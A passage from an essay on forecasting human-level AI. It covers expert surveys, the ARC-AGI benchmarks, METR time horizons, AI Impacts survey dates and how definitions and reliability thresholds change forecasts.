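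The wording matters more than the sample. Someone who thinks scaling will fail only because it needs one more modest idea would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who expects a century of stagnation. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies were starting to train models to reason. A respondent might have regarded that training as scaling or as the missing idea.

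In the same survey, 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit facts and rules as a logic program does. A few months later, language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language and no symbolic prover. This is a partial test of the respondents' view, since Olympiad problems are only one kind of reasoning, though one for which symbolic methods might have seemed indispensable.

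### Tests for the missing abilities

The AAAI report also named specific weaknesses. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the real world. This list is more useful than a general doubt because researchers could design a test for each item.

Continual learning has the least developed tests. Patel gave the clearest account of the problem in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never held a saxophone. No instructions would be good enough, yet people have to improve a language model's work in roughly this way. He proposed using real work as the test, and gave even odds that by 2028 an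 AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 one could learn any office job as easily as a person does.

The one formal score comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on ten groups of abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence. GPT-5 did far better overall than GPT-4, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Agents now get round this by keeping notes in files and reading them at the start of each session. An employer cares less about whether this counts as memory than about whether the agent stops repeating its mistakes. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) had asked for a system that avoids repeating errors by remembering the problems and solutions it has met before.

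The usual measure of long autonomous work is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could estimate only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, or two working days, because it has too few longer tasks. But failing half of all two-day assignments would be poor performance for an employee, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which real assignments often lack.

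LeCun is most confident that AI falls short in physical skills. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that, at a conference in Seoul in October, LeCun still cited a ten-year-old's chores and cars that can drive themselves anywhere as things AI cannot do. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have prepared. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots attempted 50 household jobs in a simulated home. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished jobs.

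The AAAI report's chapter on robots found no fundamental barrier. It suggested that researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks, and said the main challenge was coping with the realities of the world.

### ARC-AGI, version by version

The ability to learn an abstract rule from a few examples has been tested most thoroughly, because Chollet built a test for it. He published the first version with *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill any enclosed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if every square is right. The rules rely on little beyond counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, so wide reading does not help much.

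For years, making models larger barely helped on this test either. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it partly on the public practice puzzles, as the rules allowed. The version released four months later scored 53% on a medium setting. The sceptics were right that predicting text would not be enough on this test, but the improvement came from a new way of training the same kind of network.

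ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules or change a rule according to context. ARC-AGI-3, which followed a year later, instead consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. Sublime had complained that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, could at first play only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players cope with a new map. ARC-AGI-3 tests directly for that weakness.

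| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 3%, o3, April 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), standard harness | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter harness | No comparable figure | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

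ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level a program completes, the score is

(number of actions a person needed ÷ number the program needed)²

up to a maximum of 100%. A program that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the person would score 25%, and one that took ten times as many would score 1%. The scores near zero in March therefore did not mean that models could do nothing at all.

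The two September figures are for the same model on the same day, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, keeps the record of past moves and passes on its choices. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses a standard harness to compare models from different companies. Its provider adapter harness lets a company's own features manage what stays in the model's input as the record grows, and Astra used features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point gap suggests that most of the marks Astra lost on the standard harness were lost because it failed to keep track of what it had already seen.

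Which figure is fairer depends on the question. People play with their memories intact, so it seems reasonable to compare them with a system that combines a model with good record-keeping. The standard figure is more relevant to whether the network itself has gained the ability. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, meaning that scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between strong systems. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

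Anyone who said in March 2026 that current methods could not learn an unfamiliar game efficiently had been proved wrong by September, when the test was saturated, at least about current methods with good record-keeping. But the score does not show how the system acquired that skill. The hidden puzzles guard against memorised answers but not against practice on thousands of similar puzzles, and by Chollet's own definition, skill that comes from heavy practice is weak evidence of intelligence.

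The first version lasted five years before a model passed 85%, the second lasted about eleven months before one came within half a point of that, and the third lasted a little over five months on the more generous harness. That sequence is a weak basis for a forecast, because each version started near zero only after its designers had looked for things the models of the day did badly. A low first score showed that such gaps existed, but not how many others there were or how hard they would be to close. Chollet says artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and LeCun's chores are still examples of such tasks.

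### What missing discoveries do to a forecast

Suppose that human-level machine intelligence requires three more discoveries and that each has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The three discoveries may well not be independent. A single advance in how networks learn might supply lasting memory, better transfer and quicker physical learning. If the three come together or not at all, the chance of getting all of them is 50%. There may also be more than one way to make each discovery. Two independent approaches, each with a 50% chance of success, would raise a discovery's chance to 75%, because it would be missed only if both failed.

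| Assumption | Chance of all three within ten years |
|---|---|
| Independent, and work on each can start only when the previous one is complete | About 3% |
| Independent, with work on all three at once | 12.5% |
| Independent, with two approaches to each | About 42% |
| All three arrive together or not at all | 50% |

(The first row assumes that a discovery is equally likely at any moment once work on it has begun.) The same three discoveries, with the same 50% for each line of attack, can therefore give anything from a very low probability to about even odds. Yudkowsky has warned against the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people break an outcome into many necessary steps, give each a modest probability and multiply. They tend to forget that success at one step makes the next more likely, and that there are ways round some steps. All these figures also err on the high side, because they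 cover only the discoveries, and somebody still has to build the machine afterwards.

A forecaster can use the same sum to respond to news. One who counted the ability to learn unfamiliar games among three independent missing discoveries, and who accepts the ARC-AGI-3 result, has two left and should raise the forecast from 12.5% to 25%. If the forecaster then adds a new missing ability, the forecast returns to 12.5%. That may be justified once, when the result exposes a gap nobody had noticed. But a forecaster who does it after every result will stay at 12.5% however many tests machines pass.

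### Could AI find the missing pieces?

All this assumes that people make the discoveries at their usual pace, but Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their systems now do part of the work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software that May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Amodei wrote the same month that AI improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry".

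OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

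These are companies' measurements of their own products, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate who was leading the work. Even if the figures are right, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of research. If writing code takes up 40% of a project and AI does 80% of that instantly, the project still takes 68% as long as before, so it goes about one and a half times as fast. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software generally. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

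*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, is the most direct outside check. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers that people had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' writers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and newer models have come out since. But the agents did well at the engineering that Anthropic's 80% counts and failed at the open-ended research that a search for missing ideas would require.

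*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a strong form of the sceptical view, that today's systems may be unable to invent the designs that would replace them. This seems too strong for ideas that are easy to test. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to propose changes to programs and kept the ones that scored best, which is much like the way Stockfish improves. One change it found sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting the total training time by 1%.

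A new design for learning is harder to score. Gundlach's team found that most innovations made little difference on small networks, which agents could test by the thousand, and that the transformer's large advantage appeared only as the computation grew. An automated researcher that ranked ideas by small experiments might have passed over the transformer. To find the next such design, it would need either large training runs, which are slow and expensive whoever designs them, or a theory that predicts the results of large experiments from small ones.

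## How much do forecasts depend on what "human level" means?

Pat Hayes told Kruel that nobody could answer his question about dates, because "human-level intelligence" is not a meaningful idea. He said intelligence has too many sides to be measured on a single scale, as sea level is. Computers were already far better than people at calculation and worse at other things, so he preferred to call them "non-human". He expected self-driving cars to become much better drivers than people without becoming artificial people. If Kruel meant an accurate copy of a human being, like HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Hayes said it would never be built. He said that nobody needs one, and that HAL failed in its mission because it was human enough to have a nervous breakdown.

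Hayes is right that a machine has no overall level until somebody decides how much each ability counts, but people can set a threshold without one. A machine meets the threshold if it does every job on a list at least as well as a typical person, even if it does some of them far better. People only have to agree on the list and on what counts as doing each job.

Nils Nilsson had a similar doubt and replaced Kruel's question with his own. His "employment test" measures how many human jobs a machine could do. He estimated when AI would be able to do about 80% of these jobs at least as well as people, giving a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

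The test still leaves some decisions to make. Eighty per cent of jobs could mean 80% of occupations or 80% of workers. The United States has about 2,000 astronomers and roughly four million home health and personal care aides, and each group is one occupation. The list of jobs also has to stay fixed. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, so tractors would account for much of the progress on a test based on the jobs of 1900. A set of narrow systems, one for each job, could also pass even if none of them could learn a new job.

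### How Kruel reworded his question

Kruel first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence". In later interviews he asked about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, so the machine no longer had to be able to drive, do housework or hold a conversation.

A LessWrong reader pointed out that machines acquire abilities at different times, so one that catches up with people in its worst field will probably be far ahead in its best, and so never "roughly as good" in all four at once. The reader suggested adding "(or better, perhaps unevenly)", which makes human performance a minimum, so the date depends only on the field where machines take longest to reach it. Kruel agreed, and the words appear in the final questions that Gyrodiot reproduces.

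In this small group, the even-odds date depended far more on the respondent than on the definition. Monica Anderson, who had founded an AI company, gave even odds by 2026 for the four fields and by 2018 for a program that truly understood a language as well as a 14-year-old, a difference of eight years. Among the people who answered about the four fields, the even-odds dates ran from Loosemore's 2020 to Korb's 2200, a difference of 180 years.

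### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups using fixed definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports its 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to forecast when such machines would be feasible, regardless of whether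 anyone would adopt them.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
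| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Only part of each sample answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations.)

The last row comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's dates and describes the sample. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The respondents had not yet seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

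A reply rate of 10% could bias the results. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates, but they could not check for differences they had not recorded, such as how much a person already worried about AI. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts drew its list from.

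Even the form of the question had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Both groups were given the same definition and respondents were assigned at random, so the 17-year difference comes from the form alone.

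### Every task or every occupation?

The 69-year gap of 2023 is hard to justify from the definitions. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. For any given year, it should therefore be true that

P(machines can do every occupation) ≥ P(machines can do every task)

The people who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance for occupations should have been at least 50% by then. Instead, the people who answered about occupations gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. The two groups cannot both be right, but no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, because different random groups in these surveys generally received different versions of a question.

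Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could account for some of the difference, though researchers would have to expect very serious disruption for it to add 69 years to their forecasts.

The other difference they mention seems more promising. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. So these respondents had a hard case in mind when they answered, while nobody had asked the other group to think of a hard task.

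People may also understand a "task" as something small and well specified, such as translating a page. But a translator also has to notice when a contract contradicts itself and decide whether to call the client. The survey's definition counts these as tasks too. If respondents left them out, the earlier dates are forecasts of something easier than high-level machine intelligence.

Part of the gap may come from how the dates were calculated. 2116 was 93 years away, and people asked about fixed years usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for later years came from the fitted curve.

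In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. A field judged to have covered a third of the distance in ten years would need 20 more at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the task question's 24 years than to the other question's 93. This mildly supports the earlier dates, though people may easily overlook the hardest part of the remaining distance.

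In his reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski found that people had reported the task dates far more widely than the occupation dates. He combined the two questions into one estimate, partly because separate results let people pick the one they prefer. Combining them has the drawback of averaging two answers that cannot both be right. But anyone who quotes the task date of 2042 as what AI researchers expect should add that similar researchers, asked about jobs in the same survey, said 2098.

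### Dates under other definitions

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term "high-level machine intelligence" before AI Impacts did, but for something easier to achieve. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 170 people about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

Metaculus, a website where people enter and update forecasts, has two questions with detailed conditions. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, solve Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, answer questions across many subjects and write programs.

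The Forecasting Research Institute asks about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Futures, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast | What machines must be able to do | When asked | 50% date |
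|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | About 80% of jobs | 2011–2012 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2012–2013 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
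| Metaculus | The "weakly general" list | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The "general" list | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo of AI Futures | All the coding at an AI company | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |

The rows differ in more than their definitions. The two Metaculus questions come closest to a fair comparison, because many of the same people probably answered both and the forecasts come from the same month. The forecast for the harder list is about four years later.

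Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, also shows how one forecaster's date can depend on the definition. He puts even odds on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He separately gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to. Defining human level by use instead of ability would therefore move his date to around the mid-2040s.

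Forecasts can depend just as much on who makes them. Answering the same question in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023.

Forecast dates also change with the news. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the task date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier. Metaculus's date moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and by July 2026 it was 2032.

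A precise definition does not remove disagreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. It is clear what solving one of these problems means, so most of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve.

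The institute's 2050 needs particular care. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and the date at which it reaches 50% is later still. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047 on the same assumption.

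The institute's definition leaves out physical work, so it is easier to meet than AI Impacts' in that respect, yet its forecast date is later. Its requirement of 90th-percentile performance may explain part of this, but AI Impacts sets a high standard too, requiring machines to be better than human workers at everything. Much of the difference probably comes from who was asked and the form of the question.

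The institute has had to correct its wording before. It often asks panelists to predict what share of their colleagues will later choose a given answer. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute's report first presented this as a probability, then corrected it after readers of *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected. A predicted share can be very different from a probability. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", they would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

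### Which people, and at what cost?

Researchers also disagree about whether machines have already reached human level. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside the systems' training. As Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, 22.3% thought such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is small and may not represent the field, but it shows that researchers given the same definition can disagree about whether existing machines meet it.

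Chess shows how this can happen even when everyone agrees about a machine's ability. In 1967 Mac Hack played in tournaments with a rating well above a casual player's 1000. Belle became a master in 1983, and in 1988 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Machines therefore reached "human level" at chess anywhere from 1967 to 1997, depending on which humans they are compared with.

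The choice of comparison group matters more when few people have a skill. Most adults cannot read Hungarian at all, so a program that translates it badly is still better than the average person, though worse than every translator. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with this by comparing machines only with adults who have the relevant skill. It replaces the single threshold with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and a final level for machines that outperform everyone.

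Adding a price limit to the definition can change the date again. Deep Blue was a specially built supercomputer that would have cost more to hire than a grandmaster. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 at a tournament in Buenos Aires. By AI Impacts' standard of "better and more cheaply", machines reached the top level at chess sometime between Deep Blue and Pocket Fritz 4.

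### How often must it succeed?

Ratings turn reliability into a number. If a player scores a share s of the available points, counting a draw as half, the player's lead over the opponent is

400 × log₁₀(s ÷ (1 − s))

A machine that is "better than the world champion" could be one that usually wins a match narrowly or one that wins almost every game. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, or 58%, in its rematch with Kasparov, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 60 points. It would have needed a lead of about 240 points to score 80% and about 800 to score 99%. Stockfish's rating of around 3700 is a little over 800 points above Carlsen's record of 2882.

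METR's time horizons show the same effect in work on computers. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success it was only 27 minutes. METR assumes that a model's odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ length of task)^k

where k measures how quickly success falls off. For Opus 4.5 the two published horizons, 289 and 27 minutes, imply that k is about 0.58. An eight-hour task then has odds of about 0.74, or a 43% chance of success. Working the other way, the length of task at which the model succeeds 90% of the time is about 7 minutes, and for 99% it is about 7 seconds.

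The last two figures come from extending the curve well beyond what METR measured. Any test has some tasks with unclear instructions or faulty scoring, so a model may never appear to reach 99%, however good it is. The 50% figure is also uncertain, since METR's margin of error ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The required success rate can change which of two models ranks higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success, shorter than Opus 4.5's, but its 32-minute horizon at 80% was slightly longer. Opus might therefore suit a buyer who could easily retry failed work better than one who needed it right the first time.

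Suppose a person charges $200 for a job, and a model can attempt it for $5 and succeeds half the time. If the attempts are independent, the average cost of a finished job is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

If a check costs $20, the model's price is $50, well below the person's. But if checking takes as long as doing the job and costs $200, the price rises to $410, even though the model's ability is the same. The calculation also favors the model, because a model that fails a job once is more likely than average to fail it again.

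People are not perfectly reliable either, and some of those METR timed failed at their tasks. Many of the professionals METR compares with the models would not meet a standard of 99% success on five-hour tasks. A fair comparison would use the success rate a competent person achieves on the same work, which is far higher for dispensing medicines than for finding an obscure software bug.

### A score for general intelligence

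In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with a single percentage. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities, worth ten points each, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

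The breakdown is more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. It got 4 for visual processing, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new memories.

The theory doesn't require the ten abilities to count equally, and changing their weights can change the overall score a lot. GPT-5 scores 36 out of 40 points (90%) on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six abilities. An employer hiring people to write reports could reasonably care mostly about the first group, but would also need them to remember things from one day to the next.

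A second weakness is that adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that an AI with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would be badly impaired. Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the ten scores in a way that penalises unevenness, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. Multiplying the scores together would lower it to zero.

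A theory of how people differ is also a doubtful guide to machines, since skills that go together in people need not go together in a network, as with chess. The list leaves out physical skill, so a machine could score 100 without being able to pick up a cup. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say they are defining human-level AI rather than AI that can replace human workers.

They also give no credit for workarounds, such as putting a huge amount of text into a model's input to make up for its lack of lasting memory. An agent that keeps good notes could therefore still score zero for memory.

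The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later models are hard to add because the paper describes kinds of task instead of setting a fixed exam. This means companies cannot train a model on the questions, but two groups testing the same model could choose different questions and get different totals.
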